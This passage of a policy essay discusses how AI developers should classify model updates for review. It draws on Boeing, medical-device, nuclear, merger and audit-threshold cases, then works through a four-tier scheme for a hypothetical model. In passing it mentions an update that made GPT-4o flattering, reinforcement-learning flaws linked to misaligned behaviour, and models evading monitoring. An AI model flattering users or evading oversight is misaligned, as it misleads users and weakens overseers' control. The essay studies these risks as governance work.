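The maker's decision need not be final. Suppose Tern's makers ship 500 updates in a year and classify all of them themselves, and an outside reviewer re-examines 50 at random. If the makers put 25 updates in too low a tier, the reviewer has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If they made only one mistake, the chance is just 10%. Random sampling is therefore likely to reveal frequent misclassification but unlikely to catch a single dangerous update. To catch one, the reviewer also needs to look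 at every change of certain kinds, however the maker classified it. The NRC staff drew a similar lesson from San Onofre and planned to update inspection procedures to flag major modifications that may need expert inspection before the plant operates.

### What made the difference

Every maker, including the thousands that classify changes correctly, has a commercial reason to prefer the lighter route. At Boeing the incentive was unusually direct, because the technical pilot expected personal blame if the regulator required more training. An AI company can't remove the pressure to release, but it can make sure that the pay and reputation of whoever classifies a change don't depend on the launch date. Giving that person a regulator's title isn't enough, because Boeing's authorized representative was supposed to act for the FAA but remained a Boeing employee, and approved the plan to play down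 MCAS.

Written reasons helped investigators in two of these cases. Congress learned from Boeing's minutes that cost and training had influenced how employees described MCAS, and inspectors could examine Edison's 50.59 evaluation. But the minutes stayed inside Boeing until after 346 people had died. A written reason protects the public only if somebody outside the project reads it in time. It should also answer a question about safety. If Boeing's employees had been required to explain in writing what MCAS could do that speed trim couldn't, they could not have answered that "there may be greater certification and training impact."

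Outside checking failed in different ways. For Olympus, it came four years late. The FDA examined the changes to heart leads separately, and NRC inspectors visited San Onofre in 2009 but overlooked the new design. Some people at the FAA knew about the expanded MCAS, but those deciding on training did not. An AI company could easily repeat the FAA's mistake by telling its cybersecurity reviewers about a new tool but not telling the team that studies how the model treats distressed users. A single change log that every reviewer can read would make this less likely.

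The reference version matters after approval as well as before. The FAA chose Level B for an aircraft whose MCAS worked only in fast turns, and Boeing kept relying on that decision for an aircraft whose MCAS worked at almost any speed. The approval should have named the version it covered and lapsed when that version changed. For a chatbot, this would mean recording the exact weights, system prompt, tools and filters that reviewers examined, so that anyone can check whether the product on sale is still the approved one.

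## How numerical thresholds are avoided

Olympus and Boeing had to decide whether words such as "significantly" and "new" applied to their own products, and both chose the interpretation that brought less scrutiny. A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but the company usually controls the quantity being measured, so it can stay just below the threshold. Economists have found companies doing this in mergers and audits, where there are thousands of cases to count. AI has far fewer cases, and compute thresholds seem to be failing mainly because the technology has changed.

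### Mergers that nobody had to report

Before 1976, American companies sometimes merged with rivals quietly, hoping that separating the companies would be impractical by the time the authorities found out. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how Congress tried to end these "midnight mergers" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies now have to notify two federal agencies before they complete a deal above a certain size. Smaller deals are exempt, on the assumption that they rarely harm competition.

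In 2001 the minimum size for reporting a merger rose from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change to study how companies respond when scrutiny disappears. He used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in affected and unaffected groups over the same period, so that a general boom or slump in mergers doesn't distort the result. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to the weaker scrutiny.

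These companies didn't have to disguise anything, because the threshold had risen above the size of their deals. The finding is still a reason for caution about exempting a class of changes because it has been harmless so far. Small deals may have been harmless partly because companies expected someone to review them. If Tern's makers stopped reviewing fine-tunes because 200 reviewed ones had caused no trouble, the next 200 might cause some.

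Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, fairly objected that a rise in mergers doesn't show that anyone was worse off, since some mergers between competitors lower costs. In American dialysis, however, research summarised by Microeconomic Insights found that mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse, while the authorities policed reported mergers effectively. Making companies report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Patients need dialysis several times a week and can't travel far for it, so a small merger can matter more than in most industries.

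### Bunching, and how to tell it from chance

*Bunching* is an excess of cases just below a threshold, compared with the number there would be if the threshold didn't exist. Researchers can't observe that number, so they estimate it. They sort the cases into narrow bands by size, fit a smooth curve to the counts in bands well away from the threshold, and use the curve to predict the count just below it.

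Suppose the curve predicts 100 deals in the band below the merger threshold and there are 140. If deals fell into the band independently, chance would produce an excess that large less than once in 10,000 times. If the curve predicts ten deals and there are 14, the excess is also 40%, but chance would produce it about one time in seven. Deals can also cluster for innocent reasons, such as a preference for round prices. The government updates the merger threshold every year, so if the cluster moves with the threshold, a preference for round prices can't explain it.

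*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the thresholds. The targets tended to be private companies, and the contracts often had terms that left room to value the deal lower, such as payments that depended on later results. A buyer willing to pay $52 million when the threshold is $50 million might offer $46 million now and $6 million if the product sells well, then argue that the uncertain part is worth less than $4 million today. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) also links the bunching to privately held targets, which makes sense because a private company has no share price to check the valuation against.

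Bunching matters more if the deals just below the threshold are more harmful than the rest, and *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2019) suggests that they are. The paper used data on pharmaceutical projects to look for companies that bought a rival's drug in order to stop its development. Acquired drugs were less likely to be developed when they overlapped with the buyer's own products. A buyer might also drop a drug because it doesn't work, but that wouldn't explain why the effect was larger when the buyer faced weak competition or the buyer's patents had a long time to run. On a conservative estimate, about 6% of the acquisitions were made to stop a rival drug's development, and a disproportionate number of these were just below the merger thresholds.

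Most drug acquisitions were not "killer acquisitions", but the deals that most needed review were unusually likely to avoid it. A reviewer who samples AI updates should therefore take more of them from just below the approval threshold than from far below it.

### Staying small to avoid an audit

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and hire an outside auditor to check the assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a "public float" (the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold) below $75 million.

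A company can't easily set its own share price, but it has other ways to keep its float down. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) found that exempt companies below the threshold invested less than a control group, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), the rule also affected whether companies raised money by borrowing or selling shares. Extra borrowing is risky for small companies, which are already more likely to have heavy debts and go bankrupt.

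The rule gave them a reason to do this. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used the same exemption to isolate the audit rule's effects. The rule led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress intended, but it was expensive enough to reduce the market value of small companies overall. In a sample of 96 companies, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that costs were 19% higher for those without the exemption, though it warned against generalising from so few.

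A company may stay below the threshold just because it thinks the audit costs more than it is worth, so staying below doesn't necessarily mean it is hiding bad accounts. Dharmapala (2023) applied the bunching method to the $75 million threshold, and other economists have used bunching to estimate what rules cost companies. They reason that the more a company will give up to stay exempt, the more expensive it must expect the rule to be.

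Cato Institute (2022) lists float thresholds in American securities law at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, each with its own exemptions. Every threshold in a tiered system creates an incentive to stay below it, and the incentive is greatest where the duties increase most.

### A measure that goes out of date

Some companies avoid a threshold without trying. In the United States, whether a merger must be reported depends partly on the value of the target's assets in its accounts. But accounting standards don't let companies record most intangible capital, such as software or know-how they developed themselves. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that this omission had left thousands of acquisitions unreported. The buyers ended up with higher share values and markups, especially when the two companies' products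 overlapped.

Book value was a better measure when a company's worth lay mostly in factories and inventory. A rule based on it can miss a valuable software company even if nobody manipulates the figures. Investigators can deter evasion by looking closely at deals just below the threshold, but that would not catch valuable companies whose recorded assets are far below it.

Training compute has the same weakness. A model can improve in at least four ways that add little or nothing to the total.

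**Better algorithms** reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the rate. In one, the compute needed halves about every eight months, and in the others it falls threefold or fourfold a year. At those rates, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in 20 to 27 months. In roughly two years, a fixed compute threshold would therefore let through models as capable as those trained today with ten times the threshold.

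**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can also keep a model below a compute threshold. Suppose Tern took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and Tern Mini, which was trained on Tern's outputs, took 10²⁴. Counting only Tern Mini's own training would make it look harmless. But if Tern's training also counted, any model distilled from Tern would exceed the threshold, even a tiny, weak one.

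**More computation at the time of use** can also make up for less training. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem 100 times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute rules and found that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation. It can only partly replace training, though, because many of these techniques reach a plateau, as Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computation might be unable to use most of it.

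**Tools** such as a web browser or planning software need no new training, although training often helps a model use them better.

### GPT-5 and the models since

OpenAI's GPT-5 was a clear sign that a more capable model doesn't always use more training compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute goes into AI models, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding.

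Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for the compute. Most language models had received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million and $2 million. If compute fell in proportion to spending, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's threshold, could take about 2.2 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of the threshold, with no loss of performance.

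| Model | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from the hardware and training time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision estimate |
| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's reasoning about OpenAI's methods |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's largest known training run |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Anthropic's own statement |

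Grok 4 shows the opposite mismatch. xAI used far more compute than OpenAI, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI gained no significant lead.

The newest figures come from Anthropic, which, like its competitors, had previously kept them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced what AI could do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some took considerably less. The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there guessed that the Fable and Mythos models took more than 10²⁶ operations.

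If McCandlish is right, most of this year's Claude models seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic still voluntarily covers them in its Risk Reports.

Algorithms may also be improving faster than older estimates suggest. OpenAI has published the "pretraining loss" of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, the recent rate is partly catch-up and may not continue.

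### Has a developer dodged a compute threshold?

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has chosen a model's size to escape a rule. That explanation doesn't fit even GPT-5, the most obvious candidate. OpenAI released it in August 2025, before California's law took effect, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was already below that law's threshold. To get below the EU's threshold, GPT-5 would have had to use less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. Epoch AI's account is that OpenAI was short of time and got better returns from post-training, which explains GPT-5's size without the law.

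Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that it is not trying to avoid the threshold. Since June it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects this to cover more of its own models than most competitors', because it thinks it trains more efficiently. A company trying to avoid regulation by staying below 10²⁶ would be unlikely to disclose that it was below that threshold and ask the government to lower it.

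This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because there are so few models, and outside estimates of their compute are so imprecise, that outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect bunching just below 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI identified 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that it believed were below but couldn't rule out. When it tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose true figures were known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵.

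Better evidence would be a training run that stopped just short of a threshold, or an internal message that gave the threshold as the reason. Boeing's minutes show that employees sometimes write such reasons down. Developers also currently gain little by staying below California's threshold, since crossing it mainly means publishing documents that the leading companies mostly publish anyway. If crossing it meant waiting months for approval, a slightly smaller model would be much more attractive, and the history of the $75 million audit threshold suggests that some companies would build one.

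### Compute as a cheap first filter

Despite all this, there is a good case for keeping compute thresholds. Before training starts, nobody can test what a model will do, but its developer knows roughly how much compute it will take. People can also count operations without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. And a threshold of 10²⁵ operations exempts nearly all models. Of the more than 3,700 in Epoch AI's database, only 33 are above it, which is less than 1%. Many of the rest are old or tiny and nobody would have reviewed them anyway, but a small company building a modest model can tell at once that the rule doesn't apply to it.

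Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company that wants a lower total must either train less, which usually weakens the model, or lie about a quantity that leaves evidence in chip purchases and electricity bills.

Many false alarms are tolerable if a filter leads only to a quick test, but the models it misses get no test at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) says training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that somebody can monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. The first condition could fail if developers learn to train a model across many small clusters. The second is already doubtful if McCandlish is right that some frontier models fall below California's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her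 criticism is fair when a threshold is used alone, but less so when regulators lower it regularly and combine it with other triggers, as the more careful defenders in *Beyond Training* want.

### Proposals for something better

The simplest proposal is Anthropic's, to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. On the estimates above, better algorithms would cancel out this change in about two years, so the law would need a schedule for further cuts. Each cut would also cover more models. Epoch AI warns that well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

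Ord suggests a two-part threshold. It could cover any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model above about 10²⁴ whose post-training lets it benefit from heavy computation at the time of use. This would cover the reasoning models that a single threshold misses. But most leading models now have such post-training, so the lower figure would apply to nearly all of them, and someone would have to judge how much benefit counts.

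*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would include computation at the time of use in the measure. This is hard to measure because customers do much of this computing after release, and the amount varies with every question. Tern's makers could report the most computation that Tern can use on one answer, but a customer who ran it 100 times and kept the best result would exceed that figure.

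*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared metric, which would measure what training achieved rather than what went into it. Developers would agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so this limit wouldn't go out of date as a compute threshold does. For that reason, a researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it "directionally much better than just compute".

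Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and now produces much of a model's skill. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

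Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as strong. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

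Loss is therefore less likely than compute to go out of date but easier to manipulate. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer who kept one of these measures low would still have to deal with the rest. The extra measures come late, however, because a company can test a model's overall capability only after it has built the model and, in many cases, begun using it internally.

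## A tiered scheme for AI releases, worked through

No single measurement can identify every change that needs review, and the meaning of a general word such as "significant" depends on who applies it. A workable scheme has to combine several triggers. It also has to specify who classifies a change, how to handle doubtful cases, and who checks afterwards.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Classifier | Default when in doubt | Reference version | Outside check | Penalty |
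|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board, 2023 | Capability thresholds | OpenAI's executives and lawyers | None known; Murati chose review | Unclear | Microsoft, as partner | None known |
| OpenAI's current framework | "Plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | Product team, or Safety Advisory Group if unclear | The group decides | Existing reports | Directors' safety committee | Fines under SB 53 |
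| Anthropic's current policy | "Significantly more capable" | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer decides | Every model already analysed publicly | Readers of its reports | Fines under SB 53 |
| California's SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" model | Developer | None set | Developer chooses | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Developer | Reasonable grounds are enough | Last model report | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
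| US federal review | Secret hacking score, plus vaguer criteria | NSA director | Unknown | None; a fixed score | None in public | None formally |
| Drug manufacturing | Potential for harm, plus lists | Company | Middle tier for unlisted changes (EU) | Approved application | Regulator can object within 30 days | Order to stop sales |
| Olympus duodenoscope | "Could significantly affect" safety | Maker | Maker decides | Cleared device | FDA, four years late | None for the missed clearance |
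| Boeing 737 MAX training | Differences from the older aircraft | FAA group, relying on Boeing's description | Unclear | 737 NG | FAA groups that shared too little | About $2.5 billion, after two crashes |
| Nuclear plants | Eight questions | Plant operator | One "yes" means approval | Latest safety report | Inspectors sample evaluations | NRC citations |
| Securities disclosure | "Material" | Company | Doubts favour shareholders | "Total mix" of information | SEC, investors and courts | Damages and fines |
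| Merger notification | Size of the deal | The merging companies | None; smaller deals are exempt | None; a fixed amount | Two agencies | Fines |

In nearly every row, the company makes the first classification. The rules differ more in how they treat doubtful cases. Those for nuclear plants, European medicines and securities favour scrutiny, while most of the AI rules leave the decision to whoever is classifying the change. Penalties are weak almost everywhere, because they tend to be imposed after somebody is hurt and are often for something other than the misclassification.

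The comparison suggests which parts the AI rules lack, but it can't prove which design works best because these industries differ in many other ways.

### Four tiers

A scheme for Tern's makers could borrow the four levels of scrutiny from drug regulation and the wording of its standard from securities law.

| Tier | What the company does | Which changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval first | Waits until the reviewers agree, however long they take to reply | Anything on a short list, and anything a reasonable safety reviewer *would* probably consider important |
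| 2. Notice and wait | Tells the reviewers, then goes ahead after five working days unless they object | Anything such a reviewer *might* consider important, and every new kind of change |
| 3. Notice at release | Tells the reviewers on the day | Agreed kinds of change that pass agreed tests |
| 4. Periodic report | Lists the changes once a month | Kinds of change that the reviewers have agreed can hardly affect safety |

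The reviewers could be a company's safety committee or a government office, as long as nobody from the product team is among them. The list for Tier 1 should be short enough for an engineer to remember:

- a model from a new main training run;
- publication of a model's weights;
- a tool that lets the model act in a new way outside the conversation;
- removal of a safeguard or access limit that the last approval relied on;
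- wide internal use of a model that the reviewers haven't examined;
- any change to this list or to the safety tests.

The last item is there because companies also change their rules. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes that AI developers made to their safety frameworks. In one, a promise not to release a high-risk model became permission to release one with sufficient safeguards. The new policy may be sensible, but somebody outside the product team should see such a change before it takes effect. Outsiders should also help write the list, because a company that wrote its own could leave off whatever it planned to release next. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough".

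Every change first goes through the same automatic tests. The classifier picks the tier before seeing the results, which can then move the change to a higher tier but never to a lower one. A tester's doubt can also move it up, even without an explanation. If the classifier is unsure between two tiers, the change goes in the higher one.

The tests compare each version with the last one that reviewers fully examined. Suppose reviewers let Tern's monthly language updates go out under Tier 3 as long as its score on a hacking test stays within two points of that version's score. If each update adds 0.6 points, the first three go out the same day. The fourth brings the total to 2.4 points and moves up to Tier 2. If the reviewers let the five days pass without examining it, the reference version stays the same. Otherwise, an update that reviewers were too busy to examine would reset the count. A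 full review every six months covers what the tests don't measure.

For each change in the top three tiers, the person who classifies it signs a half-page statement giving the reference version, what the new version can do or tends to do differently, and the reason for the tier. An outside auditor then re-examines a random tenth of the changes released without approval, plus additional changes from just below Tier 1. If the auditor finds a change in too low a tier, the company must submit it for review, and all changes from the same team move up one tier for six months, even if no one was hurt.

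Urgent repairs don't have to wait for review. The company can always restore a reviewed version or switch a feature off. It can make any other urgent fix at once if it tells the reviewers that day and submits the fix for review within two working days. Until it has done both, it can't ship anything else for that product. A change that gives the model new capabilities or removes a safeguard doesn't qualify as an urgent fix.

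### Eight releases

| Release | Tier | Reason | A reasonable objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 2, a new flagship | 1 | New main training run | Few people would object |
| Tern Mini, trained on Tern's outputs and sold to the same customers | 2 | New weights and a lower price, but probably no new dangerous ability | Reviewers have already examined a stronger model, so Tier 3 |
| A warmer personality, trained on users' ratings | 2 | Behaviour may change in ways the tests miss | It can do nothing new, so Tier 3; or it affects every user, so Tier 1 |
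| A tool that lets Tern operate a user's computer | 1 | New way of acting outside the conversation | Competitors already sell one |
| Tern Mini's weights | 1 | Nobody can undo the release | Stronger models are already free to download |
| Tern 2 writing and running code for 2,000 employees before launch | 1 | Wide internal use of an unexamined model | Staff find a model's faults by using it |
| A filter repair against a new jailbreak | 3, by the fast lane | Waiting leaves the gap open | The repair may block innocent requests |
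| A prompt edit asking for shorter paragraphs | 4 | Agreed kind of change | Shorter answers may leave out warnings, so Tier 3 |

Tern Mini is the hardest to place, as GPT-4 Turbo apparently was for OpenAI in 2023. It is a weaker copy of an approved model, which will reassure people who worry mainly about dangerous skills, but its lower price brings more users, which will concern people who worry about reach. Tier 2 gives reviewers a week to decide which view is right. If Tern were available only to vetted companies and Tern Mini were free to everyone, the list would determine Tern Mini's tier, because the last approval would have relied on the vetting. The list should also say whether "a new main training run" covers models trained on another model's outputs, since a literal reader could apply the phrase to Tern Mini.

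Tier 2 is enough for the personality update if it's a routine adjustment and testers' doubts are grounds for moving it to Tier 1. The update resembles the one that made GPT-4o flattering, but OpenAI had reviewed that one, so a higher tier alone wouldn't have helped.

Publishing Tern Mini's weights may add little danger if better models are already free. That is a good reason to approve it quickly, but reviewers should still check it first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes tiers of access to AI systems, points out that safety updates become infeasible once weights have spread. If the reviewers are wrong about any of the other seven releases, they can at least limit further harm.

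People disagree most about internal use. Those who expect AI to speed up AI research regard it as the riskiest stage, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts it as deployment. Engineers will answer that they can't find faults in a model they aren't allowed to run. A reasonable compromise would put a trial by up to 50 closely monitored employees in Tier 2 and define "wide" internal use as use by more than 50. Some company would presumably split a larger trial into smaller ones to stay under the limit, so the auditor should count the employees in all of them together.

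### The price of a lenient classifier

Suppose Tern's makers ship 120 changes a year, four of them dangerous. Each review counts as 1 unit of loss and each missed dangerous change as 50. A bright-line rule sends 10 changes to review and catches two of the four dangerous ones, so the year's loss is 10 + (2 × 50) = 110. A judgment standard sends 25 changes to review and catches 3.2 dangerous ones on average, so the expected loss is 25 + (0.8 × 50) = 65.

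The standard's large advantage assumes that the classifier is honest and careful. Suppose the classifier lets through a share *b* of the dangerous changes that the standard should catch. If the number of reviews stays at 25, the cost rises to 65 + 160*b*. It reaches 110, which cancels the whole advantage of using judgment, when *b* is 45 ÷ 160, or about 0.28.

Raising the cost of a miss barely changes this result. If a miss costs 500, the rule costs 1,010 and the standard costs 425 + 1,600*b*, so they break even when *b* is about 0.37. The break-even point stays below 0.375 however much a miss costs, because when *b* is 0.375 the standard catches two dangerous changes, the same number as the rule, but needs 15 more reviews.

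Using both helps far more. Suppose the rule's 10 changes form the Tier 1 list, and the classifier cannot exempt them from review. The standard covers the other 15 reviews, which catch 1.2 dangerous changes on average. The classifier can then exempt only a share of those 1.2, so the cost is 65 + 60*b*.

| Share waved through (*b*) | Rule alone | Standard alone | List plus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
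| 0 | 110 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 110 | 105 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 145 | 95 |
| 0.75 | 110 | 185 | 110 |

The list makes the scheme much less dependent on one person's honesty. Auditing 10 more changes a year would cost about 10, which is worthwhile if the prospect of an audit lowers *b* by 0.17, even if the auditor never catches anything. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous change they see, so it overstates how well all three designs would work.

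### What others have proposed

Several recent papers sort changes to AI systems in a similar way. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that rewrite parts of themselves, and would assign each change to a tier before anyone evaluates it. A change of wording might be low-impact, and a new way of retrieving memories might be medium-impact. Changes to safety controls, or to the agent's permission to act in the outside world, would be high-impact and might need stricter tests or a human decision. But each organisation defines its own tiers, a weakness this scheme shares with SB 53.

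For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation when a change affects the robot's core behaviour or the physical actions it is authorised to take. It also warns against accepting an update merely because the average benchmark score improved, since an average can hide a new danger.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about reference versions. If an organisation runs an agent on another company's model and that company releases a new version, the organisation would have to suspend the agent until it passed validation again, with no exceptions in the two highest-risk tiers. This follows from approving one exact version. The rule would also be disruptive, so it suits an agent that moves money better than one that drafts emails.

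Other proposals follow the FDA's change plans, in which changes are agreed in advance. The EU's AI Act already allows this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as credit scoring. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that if a system keeps learning after release, changes its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A change to the system's intended purpose does count, and requires a new assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that, after this year's amendment, duties for these systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

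*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows how a lender might use this rule. Its credit-scoring agent can improve itself only by editing the software around the model. The set of allowed edits and the test for accepting them are both fixed, so the lender can describe every version the agent could reach before deploying it. This gives reviewers unusual certainty, but it also means the agent can't improve in any way its makers didn't foresee. Few companies would accept that limit for a general chatbot, though it could work well for Tier 3. American bank regulators offer no equivalent template, and the guidance they issued in April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI.

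The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would improve on California's law by requiring a Commerce Department official to write criteria for a "substantial modification" within 180 days, so developers could no longer settle the meaning alone. The criteria are needed because the bill's own definition is circular. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. It might also miss a retrained personality, unless the result counts as a new model. The official could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. ARI starts from the same figure but would have the regulator review and adjust it regularly, because models trained with less compute may eventually match today's best.

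Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it avoids writing technical standards into law and instead licenses independent organisations to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. That flexibility leaves a lot of work for one new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists its tasks, which include licensing the verifiers and setting minimum requirements for frameworks, as well as defining modifications. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

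ARI's blueprint borrows directly from securities law. The largest developers would report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. As under the SEC's rule, they would not have to wait for approval. Because the four days start at discovery, a company would gain less than it does under the SEC's rule by taking longer to decide whether a change is material.

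### Delay, cost and small developers

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants the government or licensed auditors to vet frontier models before release, but concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years while new models appear every few months. In the worked example, 95 of the 120 changes wouldn't have to wait. Tier 1 still needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, by which reviewers must approve the change, refuse it or name the evidence they lack. A missed deadline should lead to more reviewers and an explanation to the company. It shouldn't count as approval, because that would be reckless for a release that nobody can reverse.

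Uncertainty can be worse for a company than a fixed wait. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get federal approval. A published list and written reasons would remove much of that uncertainty, though the "reasonable reviewer" standard would leave some.

The cost objection is stronger, because the case for a broad standard depends on reviews being fairly cheap. If each review cost 4 units instead of 1, the rule and an honestly applied standard would both cost 140 a year, and any leniency would make the standard worse. Good reviews may well be expensive. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing group, at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. ARI expects examinations to outgrow what government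 staff can handle and would eventually let private auditors share the work.

Sexton warns that private auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. To prevent this, ARI proposes passing the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer, and, in the final phase, having the government choose one of each developer's two auditors. An auditor whom Tern's makers can't choose or dismiss has much less reason to please them.

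The same paperwork takes up a much larger share of a small developer's staff. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. The House bill partly does this. Its annual audits apply only to developers with at least $1 billion of spending on AI and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, although every developer above the compute threshold must publish reports. Limits like these spare start-ups, but they don't determine which of a large company's 120 changes need review.

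Size is also a poor guide to danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) makes this point about companies that modify other developers' models, and adds that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A five-person firm could do that to Tern Mini once the model's weights were public. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, would cover every developer training above 10²⁶ operations and let regulators add risky projects between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, as the Federal Reserve can choose which mid-sized banks face tougher requirements. That would catch some dangerous small projects, but not fine-tuning that uses little compute.

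A lighter version of the tiers would suit most small developers. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. These companies commit to a few conditions that keep their models low-risk, and take on fuller testing and safeguards once any condition fails. Similarly, a small company could keep only a change log and the Tier 1 list until its model passed an agreed score on a hacking or virology test.

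Small companies also gain more than large ones from published rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this case against the White House's unpublished framework. OpenAI can keep staff in Washington to find out what reviewers want, but a company of 20 people needs to look it up.
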